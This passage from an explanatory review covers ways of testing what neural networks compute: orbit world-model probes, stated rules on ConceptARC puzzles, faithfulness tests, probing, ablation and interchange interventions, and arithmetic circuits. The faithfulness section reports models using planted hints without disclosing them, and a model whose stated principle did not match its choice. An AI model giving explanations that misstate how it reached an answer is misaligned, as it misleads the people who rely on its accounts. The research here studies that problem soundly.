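By this formula, doubling the number of bins requires about 2.2 times as much data to keep the map equally good. With 7,000 bins, improvement slowed once the data were plentiful, so more data alone may not be a practical remedy.

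The simpler solution is to feed in the coordinates as ordinary numbers. Vafa and colleagues had tried this, but it worked less well. Liu and colleagues attribute this to small errors that build up as the network predicts from its own earlier predictions. They added random noise to the past positions during training so that the network learned to handle such errors. Once they tuned the noise level, ordinary numbers gave more accurate orbits than bins at every amount of data they tried.

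This still didn't produce Newton's law. For that, they had to limit how far back the network could look. When the time step Δt is short, two positions are enough to compute the next one:

next ≈ 2 × current − previous + Δt² × acceleration.

The acceleration comes from the force, so a network that is given only two positions has to compute something equivalent to the force. A network that is given a hundred positions can instead fit an ellipse to them and continue the curve. Liu and colleagues trained both kinds and used internal probes to look for the force and for the parameters of the ellipse, such as its length and width.

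| Past positions available | R² for the force | R² for the ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | about 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | about 0.998 |

These results show that a general-purpose transformer can learn to represent the force of gravity without anyone building the law into it, so the failure that Vafa and colleagues found is not a limit of transformers as such. But the evidence is narrower than theirs, because Liu and colleagues used one planet at a time and a star of fixed mass. The force therefore depended only on position, and the networks never had to account for the masses. Liu and colleagues also did not run the inductive bias probe on their own networks, so it is unknown whether a network that represents the force this well would also extrapolate from it on a new task.

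The reply strengthens the point about accuracy. The networks with the long history predicted orbits more accurately than those with the short one, so a developer choosing by accuracy would have picked Kepler's model. Christou, Kar and colleagues (2026), in *Where Structure Enters a World Model*, found something similar with other orbit transformers. Adding a component that compares the bodies' positions and motions cut forecasting error by more than two thirds, but internal probes were no better at recovering the direction of acceleration from the network.

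In a blog post, *Transformers don't learn Newton's laws?*, Liu writes that when a model has only one task, several world models may do it equally well. He suggests training on more varied motion, including chaotic systems, where continuing an ellipse fails but Newton's law still works. This would add examples from the disagreement set to the training data.

The post also says that Vafa and colleagues' transformer was learning Kepler's model. This claim goes further than the evidence, which comes from new networks trained on ordinary numbers. The original transformer had such a poor map of space that it may have learned neither model.

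### What a low score can mean

Fine-tuning changes the model being tested. Vafa and colleagues accept this because they define a foundation model as a learning algorithm, which takes in a dataset and returns a function. Their scores therefore measure what the model will learn next, which is only indirect evidence about the function it computes now. A network might apply Nested perfectly to every string and still learn to predict new labels from a different feature that is easier for fine-tuning to use.

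Christou and colleagues give a reason to take this possibility seriously. They fine-tuned several orbit transformers to predict forces from 25 examples per orbit. The models that had already trained on force labels predicted the force's direction better than the plain model in only 21 of 48 cases. Either fine-tuning made little use of what these models had learned about force, or they had never learned much. The second explanation is plausible because on one orbit, the force predictions of some related models were no better than always predicting the same direction. The comparison also used only one seed, and its stars were about 100 times heavier than any in training.

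The scores also depend on the number of fine-tuning examples. The pretrained Othello transformer had an R-IB of 0.86 and a D-IB of 0.36 with 10 examples, but an R-IB of 0.58 and a D-IB of 0.85 with 500. A comparison between models is therefore only fair if they all get the same number of examples. The number of training steps matters too, especially for the RNN, whose R-IB fell from 0.76 to 0.55 as the steps increased from 10 to 500.

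The choice of inputs can create a shortcut in the probe. In randomly chosen Othello games, two move lists that lead to the same board almost always contain the same moves in a different order. A network could then treat those two lists alike based only on which moves occurred. Vafa and colleagues removed this shortcut by using only reorderings of a single ten-move opening.

A tester also has to guess the set of states in advance. A low score shows that the model doesn't extrapolate from those states, but it doesn't show what the model uses instead, which Vafa and colleagues name as a limitation. They identified the grouping by legal moves only because they thought to test for it.

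In the orbit probe, a network may represent the right states and still score low, because the score also depends on how the reference learner describes those states. If the masses are known, a planet's position and velocity determine its ellipse and its place on it, and vice versa, so Newton's and Kepler's descriptions cover the same states. But the probe's labels were linear functions of Newton's quantities, which makes them complicated functions of the ellipse. A network that represented every orbit perfectly in Kepler's terms could therefore extrapolate badly from 100 examples and get a low score. Running the probe again with labels that are simple functions of the ellipse would help distinguish such a network from one that doesn't represent the state at all.

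## Asking the model to state its rule

Every test so far requires the tester to think of the candidate rules in advance. With a language model, the tester can ask for the rule along with the answer. Judges then classify the stated rule as intended, unintended but consistent with the examples, or wrong. This can reveal heuristics that the tester would not have guessed.

Beger and colleagues used the method to separate performance from competence, a distinction they take from cognitive science. Performance is observed behaviour, such as a test score. Competence is the general ability the test's designers want to measure, and a test-taker can have either without the other.

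### One puzzle and three stated rules

Beger and colleagues take their coloured-grid puzzles from ConceptARC, a simpler relative of the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), which François Chollet introduced in 2019 as a test of abstract reasoning. The solver sees demonstrations of a transformation and has to apply it to a new grid. ConceptARC covers 16 concepts, such as "above and below", with 30 test grids for each. Beger and colleagues count each of the 480 grids as a task. Models usually receive the grids as text, with a digit from 0 to 9 standing for each colour.

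In one puzzle, the intended rule is to remove the top and bottom objects. Here is an invented example of the same kind, where 0 is the background:

```
Before           After            New grid
2 0 0 0          0 0 0 0          2 2 2 2
0 0 0 0          0 0 0 0          0 0 0 0
0 5 5 5          0 5 5 5          0 5 0 0
0 0 0 0          0 0 0 0          0 0 0 0
3 3 0 0          0 0 0 0          3 3 0 0
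```

For the real puzzle, a human participant and two of the models stated three different rules. The table applies them to the invented grids:

| Stated rule | Removed from the example | Removed from the new grid | Class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the top and bottom objects (human participant) | the 2 and the 3s | the 2s and the 3s | intended |
| Sort the shapes by size, then by colour digit, and remove the first two (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | the 2 and the 3s | the 5 and the 3s | unintended but consistent |
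| Remove every object of the smallest size (o3) | the 2 | the 5 | wrong |

Gemini's rule fitted all the demonstrations in the real puzzle but gave the wrong answer on the test grid. The rule also broke ties using the digits, which the puzzle's designers meant as arbitrary labels.

### What the models and people stated

o3 answered 77.1% of the tasks correctly when given them as text without tools, compared with 73% for people, who saw the puzzles as images. The judges mostly read rules from runs in which the models could execute Python code, where o3 scored 75.6%. About 27% of the correct answers from o3 and from Gemini came with an unintended or wrong rule, compared with about 19% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 7% for people.

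The human figure is the least certain. The judges couldn't classify the rules behind about 19% of people's correct answers, because those rules were missing or unclear. If none of those answers relied on the intended rule, the human figure would be 26%, about the same as o3's. That is unlikely, since 91% of the rules the judges could classify were the intended ones. The original experiment also collected no rules for wrong answers, and nobody has tested whether people given grids of digits would take the same shortcuts as the models.

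To compare accuracy with stated rules over all the tasks, one has to include the wrong answers too. The figures for text in the last column below follow from the published percentages:

| Model and format (with Python) | Correct answer | Intended rule stated |
|---|---|---|
| o3, text | 75.6% | 57% |
| Gemini, text | 60.4% | 46% |
| Claude, text | 55.0% | 57% |
| o3, images | 29.2% | 40.0% |
| Gemini, images | 5.8% | 23.5% |
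| Claude, images | 6.9% | 14.4% |

On text, o3 was about 20 points more accurate than Claude, but the two stated the intended rule equally often. Much of o3's lead therefore came from correct answers for which it stated a different rule. Unintended rules also led to errors, since about half of o3's wrong answers on text came with a rule that fitted the examples but was not the intended one.

With images, accuracy alone understates how often the models found the rule. They often described the right transformation but then produced a grid of the wrong size or put an object slightly out of place. The judges found such visual errors in about half of o3's image answers and more than three quarters of Gemini's.

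### How reliable the classifications are

One member of the team classified each rule, a second reviewed it, and the whole team discussed doubtful cases. In a separate check, four judges independently classified 192 rules. Pairs of judges agreed on 84.8% of rules on average, and their average Cohen's kappa was 0.70, where 1 is perfect agreement and the score corrects for chance. This agreement is good enough to compare percentages over hundreds of rules, but any single label is debatable.

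A model may also state a different rule when asked again. Beger and colleagues ran each model three times on 48 of the test grids. The overall percentages hardly changed between runs, but the stated rule got the same label all three times in only 54% to 56% of cases. Some of this variation probably comes from the judges. *Failing to Falsify* (2026) reports a related check in which a small model, Qwen3-8B, restated its current hypothesis ten times from the same point in a conversation. The new statements agreed with the original 81.6% of the time. A stated rule is therefore evidence about one response, and it takes many responses to characterise a model.

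Beger and colleagues did not collect rules from models newer than these three, but they ran a small behavioural test on OpenAI's GPT-5.2. They replaced the ten digits in ARC's public evaluation puzzles with symbols such as "&" and "@". Accuracy fell from 77% to 63% in one run and from 81% to 67% in another. They suggest the model has overfitted to the digits, though unfamiliar symbols may just be harder for it to read.

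### Ten test grids for each rule

A correct answer on one grid may come from a rule that fails on the next. Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026), in *ConceptARC at Scale*, wrote a program that generates new puzzles around the same 16 concepts, and used it to make ConceptARC-100, a set of 1,600 tasks with three examples and ten test grids each. The best of the eight open-weight reasoning models they tested, Alibaba's Qwen3.5-27B, got 63.48% of the test grids right but solved all ten on only 23.17% of the tasks.

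That is still far more than chance would produce. If every answer had a separate 63.48% chance of being right, the model would get all ten right on 0.6348^10, or about 1%, of tasks. At the other extreme, it might solve each task completely or not at all:

| | All ten right | At least one right |
|---|---|---|
| Independent successes | 1.1% | over 99.9% |
| All or nothing on each task | 63.5% | 63.5% |
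| Qwen3.5-27B | 23.2% | 93.2% |

So successes cluster by task. We would expect this if the model found a working rule for some puzzles and only a partial one for others, but differences in difficulty would also produce clustering. For example, some puzzles may have grids that are easier to copy without mistakes.

The 23% also doesn't measure how often the model found the intended rule. A model that has the rule but gets 5% of grids wrong will get all ten right only 60% of the time. A heuristic could also pass all ten, because the test grids come from the same program as the examples. Mondorf and colleagues scored only the grids, so there are no stated rules to help decide whether a model found the intended one.

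They did find that more examples help a lot. They trained a small network with 18 million weights on the tasks' own examples. With three examples per task, it got 17.6% of the test grids right and solved 2% of the tasks completely. With 24 examples per task, it got 77.4% of the grids right and solved 58.3% of the tasks completely. For this network at least, much of the trouble was that three examples were too few to learn a general rule.

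Mondorf and colleagues also recorded Qwen3.5-27B's activations just after the third example in each puzzle. They measured how often two puzzles with the same label had more similar activations than two with different labels, where chance is 50%. In the layer with the clearest grouping, the figure was 73.4% when the label was the operation (recolouring, removing, moving and so on), 64.5% when it was the ConceptARC concept, and only 57.7% when it was the way the puzzle selects which objects to change. The grouping by operation hardly weakened when they compared only puzzles whose grids looked similar.

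Grouping by operation alone is not a sign of a heuristic, since the operation is part of the intended rule. But many unintended rules get the operation right and the selection wrong, as Gemini's did when it removed two objects but chose them by size. The weak grouping by selection would fit that pattern, but Mondorf and colleagues caution that their evidence is correlational. They haven't shown that the model uses these groupings to produce its answers.

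### Whether the stated rule is the rule used

The main objection to the method is that a model could reach its answer one way and describe another. Beger and colleagues checked how often the stated rule described the grid that the model produced, whether or not the grid was correct. The rule described the grid in 92% to 98% of cases, depending on the model and the format.

This shows that the rules are usually related to the answers, but it is weak evidence about how the model computed the answers. Many rules produce the same grid, and the check used only the one grid the model had just answered. The model also wrote the rule and the grid together after reasoning, so it could have worked out the grid first and then written a rule to fit it. Even a rule that matched every answer would not show which steps the model took, as with the two clerks who check parentheses in different ways.

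Asking for the rule as a computer program allows a stricter check, because anyone can run the program on new grids without a judge. In *PotARCin*, Beger, Yi and Mitchell (2026) did this with five newer models, including GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. In separate conversations, they also asked each model to use the same rule in other ways, such as judging whether a pair of grids follows it or making up a new pair. When a model's program was correct but one of these other answers was wrong, the program agreed with that answer only 21.1% of the time.

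They conclude that models often contradict a rule they have correctly formalised. Part of the disagreement follows from how they selected the cases, since a program that handles a grid correctly must conflict with a wrong answer about it. The figure does rule out the explanation that the mistakes mostly come from applying the stated program consistently, but it doesn't show how often the models contradict themselves overall. Because each request began a new conversation, a model may also have inferred a different rule each time.

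A model may also have learned a rule that it fails to state. In *Beyond Prediction* (2026), Liu, Wan and Liu gave four older open models 100 or 200 labelled examples, enough to leave only one possible rule. The models often predicted new labels accurately but stated the rule badly, typically by adding irrelevant conditions. Some of this gap comes from the scoring, since a stated rule that is wrong on 3% of inputs counts as a failure but would lower accuracy by only three points. In an earlier study, *Can Language Models Explain Their Own Classification Behavior?* (2024), a fine-tuned GPT-3 often named the right words but stated the wrong rule. For example, when the true rule was that a text contains "bat" at least three times, it wrote only that the text repeats the word.

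### Whether written reasoning does any work

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and researchers can test whether the answer depends on it. Dalton (2026), in *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, did this for whole-number addition, where every carry is known. Dalton compared three versions of the open model Olmo-3-7B, saved after successive stages of training: imitating worked answers, learning from preferences between answers, and reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers.

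When one version finished a sum from another's written working, its accuracy depended mainly on which version had written the working. The last version's working led to more correct answers, whichever version read it. Dalton then blocked the model's access to chosen statements in its own working. Blocking only the statement that used a carry changed the relevant digit about as often as blocking a random statement. But also blocking the statement before it, where the model had usually worked out the carry, disrupted the last version more than blocking a random pair did.

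This suggests that the last version does use its written carries and can recover one from a neighbouring line, though the evidence is imperfect because blocking the pair also disturbed other digits. The second version was about as sensitive to statements about carries, but its accuracy didn't improve as much, so accuracy is a poor guide to how far a model depends on what it writes. Dalton could also read carries from the activations but could not reliably control the answer by changing them. Outsiders can't run either kind of experiment on o3 or the other closed models whose rules Beger and colleagues collected.

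Other work on faithfulness, the degree to which a model's explanation reflects how it reached its answer, has had mixed results. A common test plants a hint in the question and checks whether a model that follows the hint mentions it. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) cites a 2025 finding that reasoning models disclose their use of a hint in only 1% to 20% of cases, and a 2026 comparison in which faithfulness ranged from 39.7% to 89.9% across 12 open models. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites evidence that written reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to do the task, but also that models often keep writing long after they have settled on an answer. A model can easily use a hint about a multiple-choice question without writing anything down, but would probably find it harder to work out an unfamiliar grid puzzle that way, so the low figures for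 hints may not apply to such puzzles.

### Testing an explanation by its predictions

A more general test is whether an explanation helps someone predict what the model will do next. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, showed other language models a question and a model's answer, then asked them to predict its answer to a similar question, with and without its explanation. If A is the accuracy of the predictions with the explanation and B the accuracy without it, the score is

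(A − B) / (1 − B),

the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers. If the predictors are right 80% of the time without the explanation and 86% with it, the score is 0.3.

All 18 models tested, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, scored above zero, from 0.11 to 0.37. A model's own explanations helped predictors more than explanations written by other models that had given the same answer. However, between 5% and 15% of explanations led every predictor to the wrong answer. In one case, GPT-5.2 let a car continue into four men rather than swerve into four women, and explained that it would not take active measures when the numbers were equal. But when the sexes were swapped, it chose to swerve.

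A model's explanation can sound better without predicting its behavior better. In *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026), models tried to name the smallest change to a text that would alter their own decision. Larger models were right more often. One way of prompting made the proposed changes more like those people would choose, but less likely to alter the model's decision.

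The tester can also change the input directly. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) automated such experiments on ordinary user requests in *Would this change your answer?*. In one, Google's Gemma-3-27B was given a short function with inputs named "max" and "min", and it stated the wrong range of results in 26 of 30 responses. After the experimenters renamed the inputs "a" and "b", it made the mistake once in 30, which is strong evidence that it had relied on the names rather than the arithmetic. A tester could check Gemini's rule in the ConceptARC puzzle the same way, by giving it grids in which the top object is the largest and seeing whether it removes the top and bottom objects or the two smallest.

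## Reading and altering the network's internals

Anyone who has a network's weights can examine its computation directly instead of relying on its answers or explanations. For each input, the layers produce activations, the intermediate numbers they pass on, and an experimenter can record these or overwrite them and let the computation continue. Three kinds of procedure use this access. An internal probe tests whether the activations contain a given quantity. Ablation and activation patching test whether a component affects the output. An interchange intervention tests whether an internal state has the role that a candidate algorithm assigns to it, so it is the only one of the three that tests the algorithm itself.

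### Internal probes

Suppose an experimenter wants to know whether a network that checks parentheses tracks nesting depth. They run it on several thousand strings, record the activations h at one layer after each parenthesis, and label each recording with the true depth. A linear probe then computes Wh + b and picks the depth with the highest score. Training adjusts only W and b, not the network. If the probe is right on new strings, the activations contain the depth in a form that a simple formula can extract.

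Recovering the depth with a probe doesn't show that the network uses it. The activations also carry information about the marks themselves, so a large enough probe could compute the depth by counting them. Even if the activations clearly encode the depth, later layers may not use it.

The choice of quantity to probe for also matters. A network needs the number of openings minus closings to follow either Nested or Equal-count, so finding that number would not favour Nested. A better target is whether the number has ever dropped below zero, which is needed only for Nested.

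Control tasks help show whether a probe's accuracy reflects what the network represents or what the probe itself has learned. For a probe that labels the words in a sentence as nouns, verbs and so on, the experimenter gives every word in the vocabulary a random label, keeps it the same wherever the word occurs, and trains the same kind of probe to predict these labels. The random labels are unrelated to anything the network learned, so the probe can predict them only by memorising which word goes with which label. The probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real labels minus its accuracy on the random ones. For example, if a large probe got 97% on the real labels and 92% on the random ones, its selectivity would be 5 points, and its 97% would be poor evidence about the network. A linear probe that got 94% and 60% would have a selectivity of 34 points and provide much better evidence, even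 though its accuracy on the real labels is lower.

In their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write that probing flourished between 2016 and 2019 and produced a rich catalogue of information found in activations. They warn that researchers still need to be careful about what they conclude from the presence of information. High selectivity makes it more likely that the information was in the network in a usable form, but the experimenter has to change something to find out whether the network uses it.

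### Ablation and activation patching

In ablation, an experimenter removes a component's contribution and measures how the output changes. The component may be a single neuron, an attention head or a whole layer. Zero ablation sets its activation to zero. Mean ablation sets it to its average over many inputs, which usually disrupts the network less, because zero may be a value the later layers never received in training. Activation patching replaces the activation with the same component's activation on another input. For example, an experimenter can run a language model on "21 + 17 =", save the activation of one neuron, and insert it while the model processes "226 − 68 =". If 158 becomes less likely and 38 more likely, the neuron carries information that affects the answer.

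A component can matter to a network's accuracy without computing any part of the answer. Some attention heads in the modular addition network described below, for example, mainly make the representation of the inputs larger, and removing one could hurt accuracy. A component can also take part in the computation yet seem unimportant because others do the same job. Experimenters therefore usually compare the loss in accuracy with the loss from removing the same number of randomly chosen components, and they remove suspected components together as well as one at a time.

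### Interchange interventions

An interchange intervention starts from a complete candidate algorithm. Suppose a network adds three numbers correctly, and the candidate algorithm first computes s = a + b and then s + c. The experimenter guesses which part of the network holds s.

The base input is (1, 2, 3), for which the answer is 6. The source input is (4, 5, 6), for which a + b is 9. The experimenter runs the network on the source, copies the state that supposedly holds s, and substitutes it for the corresponding state while the network processes the base. If the guess is right, the network should now add 9 and 3 and output 12. Since 12 is not the correct answer for either input, the result would be hard to explain as general damage.

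But 12 doesn't establish that the state holds a + b. If it held b + c, the swap would give 1 + 11, which is also 12. So would a + c, because each number in the source is exactly 3 more than its counterpart in the base. The source (4, 6, 9) is a better choice:

| What the state holds | Output with source (4, 5, 6) | Output with source (4, 6, 9) |
|---|---|---|
| nothing relevant | 6 | 6 |
| a | 9 | 9 |
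| b | 9 | 10 |
| c | 9 | 12 |
| a + b | 12 | 13 |
| a + c | 12 | 15 |
| b + c | 12 | 16 |
| the whole answer | 15 | 19 |

An interchange intervention therefore needs its own disagreement set, containing pairs of inputs for which the candidate algorithms predict different outputs after the swap. The usual score is the share of pairs on which the network's output matches an algorithm's prediction. If the outputs match for every variable in the algorithm and every pair, the algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network, meaning that changing a variable in the algorithm has the same effect as changing the matching state in the network. In practice the match is partial, and a good match need not be unique (see the next section).

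Dalton's work on Olmo-3-7B shows how much the results of a probe and an intervention can differ. The probes decoded carries from the activations about equally well in the first and last of the three versions. Dalton then took pairs of sums with opposite carries into one column, chosen so that the carry should change only one digit of the answer. In an invented example, 42 + 35 has no carry into the tens column and 47 + 35 has one, so putting that carry into the first sum should change its answer from 77 to 87.

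Dalton first used a method that learns which part of an activation to swap. It gave the predicted answer for 1.6% of 64 new pairs in the first version and 12.5% in the last. Dalton then directly replaced the activations of the eight preceding tokens at one layer, which never gave the predicted answer in another 64 pairs. The carry may be spread over many places or stored in a form that these swaps miss, or the model may not use carries as the school method does. Dalton's results are not enough to tell which explanation is right, but they show that accurate probes did not guarantee that swapping activations would produce the predicted answer.

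### Modular addition: an algorithm recovered

The best-known example of reading an algorithm out of a trained network is *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023). Nanda, Chan and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer to add two numbers from 0 to 112 and give the remainder after dividing by 113. The training set contained 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs, and the model eventually got nearly all the others right.

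According to Nanda and colleagues, the network turns addition into rotation. Let P be the modulus and w = 2πk/P, where k is a whole number called the frequency. The method has four steps:

1. Represent a by cos(wa) and sin(wa), and b by cos(wb) and sin(wb).
2. Combine these to get the cosine and sine of the summed angle:
   cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb),
   sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb).
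3. Give each possible answer c the score
   cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b)) cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b)) sin(wc).
4. Add up the scores over several frequencies and output the c with the highest total.

The remainder needs no separate step, because an angle that passes a full turn starts again from zero.

Take 3 + 5 with modulus 7, where the answer is 1. At frequency 1, each unit is a seventh of a turn, or about 51.4°, so 3 is at 154.3° and 5 at 257.1°. The angles add up to 411.4°, which is a full turn plus 51.4°, the position of 1. The formula in step 2 gets there without handling any angles: (−0.90)(−0.22) − (0.43)(−0.97) is about 0.62, the cosine of 51.4°. The scores from steps 3 and 4 are as follows:

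| Possible answer | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.50 |
| **1** | **1.00** | **1.00** | **1.00** | **3.00** |
| 2 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.50 |
| 3 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.50 |
| 4 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.50 |
| 5 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.50 |
| 6 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.50 |

One frequency ranks the right answer first, but by only 0.38 over its neighbours. Using three raises the lead to 3.5, because the wrong answers that score well at one frequency score badly at another. With modulus 113, frequency 1 alone would give a lead of about 0.0015. The network used five frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.

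Nanda and colleagues call this Fourier multiplication, after the mathematics of breaking patterns into waves. They offer four kinds of evidence for it:

- **Periodic patterns.** Of 56 possible frequencies, only six had any notable strength in the network's representation of the numbers, and later parts of the network made real use of five of them.
- **The readout.** The weights that lead from the neurons to the answers consist almost entirely of ten patterns, a cosine and a sine for each of the five frequencies. What the neurons supply to each pattern matches the cosine or sine of w(a + b), as step 2 requires, with 93% to 98% of the variation explained.
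- **Single neurons.** For 433 of the 512 neurons, a simple formula in the sines and cosines of one frequency explains over 85% of the neuron's activity.
- **Ablation.** Removing any of the five frequencies from the output scores raised the loss sharply, and removing any other frequency did no harm.

The ablations are the strongest evidence here. When Nanda and colleagues deleted everything except the five frequencies from the output scores, the loss fell by 70%. If another method had been contributing much of the output, that deletion should have raised the loss. When they instead blocked the ten readout patterns, the loss rose to 5.27, which is worse than giving all 113 answers equal probability (about 4.73).

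The same analysis revealed the algorithm before held-out accuracy did. This network was a case of grokking, and it did badly on new pairs until roughly 10,000 passes through the data. Nanda and colleagues removed the five frequencies from the output at successive points in training and measured the loss on the training pairs. From about pass 1,400 to pass 9,400, this removal raised the loss more and more, so the network was increasingly relying on rotation while its held-out score still looked like that of a network that had only memorised. However, they identified the frequencies by studying the finished network, and they could not predict when the held-out score would jump.

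*Low Rank and Sparse Fourier Structure in Recurrent Networks* (2025) reports the same method in a recurrent network, where altering the weights for those frequencies affected accuracy. McCracken and colleagues have since found that a simpler formula fits the first-layer neurons best. It adds one wave in a to one wave in b, whereas the formulas in Nanda and colleagues' original account multiply the waves together.

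### Telling Clock from Pizza

The method above is the one that Zhong and colleagues call Clock. Their Pizza algorithm works from the midpoint between the points for a and b, which multiplies each Clock score by |cos(w(a − b)/2)|. With modulus 7 and frequency 1, these are the scores that the right answer gets for four sums that all equal 1:

| Sum | Clock | Pizza |
|---|---|---|
| 4 + 4 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
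| 0 + 1 | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| 3 + 5 | 1.00 | 0.62 |
| 2 + 6 | 1.00 | 0.22 |

The Pizza algorithm shrinks the scores of the wrong answers by the same factor, so 1 still has the highest score. Both algorithms are right on every input, so a behavioural test that records only the answers can't distinguish them.

Zhong and colleagues separate them with a measure called distance irrelevance. It takes the score that the network gives to the right answer for each pair, and compares how much that score varies among pairs with the same difference between a and b with how much it varies over all pairs:

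q = (average standard deviation within each difference) / (standard deviation over all pairs).

In an ideal Pizza network with one frequency, every pair with the same difference has the same score, so q is 0. In a Clock network, any variation in score has little to do with the difference, so q is closer to 1. The network that Zhong and colleagues identify as Pizza had a q of 0.17, and their Clock network had a q of 0.85.

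Distance irrelevance can be computed from the output scores alone, but a second measure, gradient symmetricity, requires access to the network's internals. It compares how a score responds to a small change in the representation of a and to the same change in the representation of b. Pizza starts by adding the two representations, so the effects should match. Clock multiplies them, so the effect of changing one depends on the value of the other. The measure is 1 for a perfect match. The Pizza network scored 0.99 and the Clock network scored 0.33.

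The network's design largely determines which pattern appears. Attention can multiply its inputs, and Zhong and colleagues trained networks with a setting that blends ordinary attention with fixed, uniform attention. As they raised the share of ordinary attention, the networks switched sharply from Pizza to Clock, and wider networks needed a higher share to switch. Only about 34% of their one-layer networks placed the numbers on circles, as both Pizza and Clock do. The rest used other arrangements, which Zhong and colleagues left for later study.

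More recently, in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) disputed that the networks classified as Clocks are Clocks. They downloaded Zhong and colleagues' two published networks and examined all the input to the first-layer neurons for one frequency. In both networks, the 3,481 inputs formed nearly the same flat disc, the shape expected from a Pizza, whereas a Clock should have given only the rim of a circle. They then trained hundreds of networks and found that those with ordinary attention and those with uniform attention were almost indistinguishable by where their neurons responded most strongly, which was near a = b in both. They conclude that the Clock circuit is possible in theory but does not occur naturally.

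The disc describes the neurons' inputs, while distance irrelevance describes the final scores, so two networks can share the disc and still differ in their scores. Whether such networks use two algorithms or two versions of one again depends on the level of detail. The dispute shows that a careful internal analysis of a tiny network, with a formula that fits well, can leave room for a competing account of the network's steps.

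### Partial rules in language models

These networks did only modular addition. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied ordinary arithmetic in four general language models: Llama3 in two sizes (8 and 70 billion weights), Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J. They call the mechanism a "bag of heuristics". By heuristic they mean a partial rule in a single neuron, which responds to some questions and makes some answers more likely. It can't answer every question by itself, so it isn't a complete candidate rule.

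They found the neurons by patching. Each prompt was a short sum such as "226 − 68 =", and they used only sums that the model got right. For every layer and attention head, and later for individual neurons, they inserted the activation from a second prompt with a different answer. If r is the right answer and r′ the answer to the second prompt, the effect is

½ [ (P*(r′) − P(r′)) / P(r′) + (P(r) − P*(r)) / P*(r) ],

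where P is the probability before the change and P* the probability after it. If the right answer falls from 80% to 40% and the other answer rises from 1% to 3%, the effect is ½ (2 + 1) = 1.5. Because the terms are ratios, a rise from 0.001% to 0.1% would give an effect of nearly 50 even if the model's answer stayed the same. A high effect is therefore only a reason to look more closely at a neuron.

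Nikankin and colleagues concentrated on the neurons in the later half of Llama3-8B because probes could recover the answer at the last position from layer 16 onwards. For a given operation, about 200 neurons per layer, or roughly 1.5%, were enough to preserve most of the model's performance. Nearly half of the neurons important for each operation were important only for that one.

To classify a neuron, the researchers mapped its activity over all pairs of numbers and compared the pairs that activated it most with the pairs that fit a simple description. If the overlap exceeded 60%, they labelled the neuron with that description. One neuron responded to subtractions with results between 150 and 180, and others responded when a number was even or fell in a certain range. This procedure labelled 91% of the important neurons.

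Together, such neurons could produce 158 without any one of them computing the exact answer. A neuron that supports results from 150 to 180 leaves 31 possibilities. One that supports results ending in 8 leaves three of those, and a neuron that supports another range can narrow these to 158.

Nikankin and colleagues tested this account with two ablations. When they switched off all the neurons with one label, accuracy on the sums that fit the label fell by an average of 29 percentage points from about 95%, and by less on other sums. When they switched off neurons with several labels that fit the same sum, accuracy fell much further. Switching off the same number of neurons with labels that did not fit had a far smaller effect. In Pythia-6.9B, removing 25 neurons per layer with fitting labels brought accuracy close to zero at every stage of training they checked. The labels therefore predict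 which neurons a given sum depends on, which is much better evidence than the overlap alone.

The account explains errors less well. Nikankin and colleagues thought the model might fail when too few neurons applied, but its wrong answers had more matching neurons than its right ones, though the neurons' total support for the right answer was slightly lower. They also note that people chose the labels, so the analysis could find only patterns that people had thought of. They add that these models treat a number such as 226 as one token, so the results may not carry over to models that read digits separately, as the school method requires.

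A label such as "result between 150 and 180" also doesn't explain how the network determined that the result is in that range, because it describes only when the neuron responds.

### The same neurons in word problems and code

If the neurons encoded habits tied to one format, the model should use different neurons for a word problem with the same numbers. Naganna, Sijan and Kalita tested this in *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (July 2026) by giving three Llama 3 models the same calculations as plain arithmetic, Python code and short word problems. Accuracy varied widely with the format. Llama-3-8B got 75% of multiplications right as plain arithmetic, 97% as code and 65% as word problems.

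They ranked the important neurons separately for each format and looked for overlap, which was greatest among the top 50 to 100 neurons per layer. They then mean-ablated neurons in the later layers. For addition and subtraction, keeping only about 100 to 500 shared neurons per layer preserved nearly all of the model's support for the right answer. Removing the shared neurons quickly destroyed that support, while removing the same number of random neurons had little effect.

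Naganna and colleagues also looked at calculations that the model got right in one format and wrong in another. Copying the shared neurons' activations from the successful run into the failed one corrected more than 97% of the failures in addition and subtraction and 80% to 85% in multiplication. Copying the activations of random neurons corrected almost none. They conclude that most such failures come from different activity in one shared circuit rather than from separate circuits.

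The transfer may have worked simply because it copied the finished answer. Both runs had the same numbers and so the same right answer, and the copied activations came from late layers, where probes can already read that answer. The result is good evidence that the shared neurons help write the answer in every format, but weak evidence about how the model reaches it. In addition, only 31% of the shared neurons on average got exactly the same set of labels in all three formats, though the sets usually overlapped a good deal.

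Other researchers describe more regular mechanisms. Naganna and colleagues cite a 2025 study, *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, which finds geometric representations of numbers that support arithmetic. They also cite work from Anthropic that finds two paths, one for the rough size of the result and one for its exact digits. Nikankin and colleagues consider the wave-like patterns found earlier in language models' addition to be one part of a more complex mechanism.

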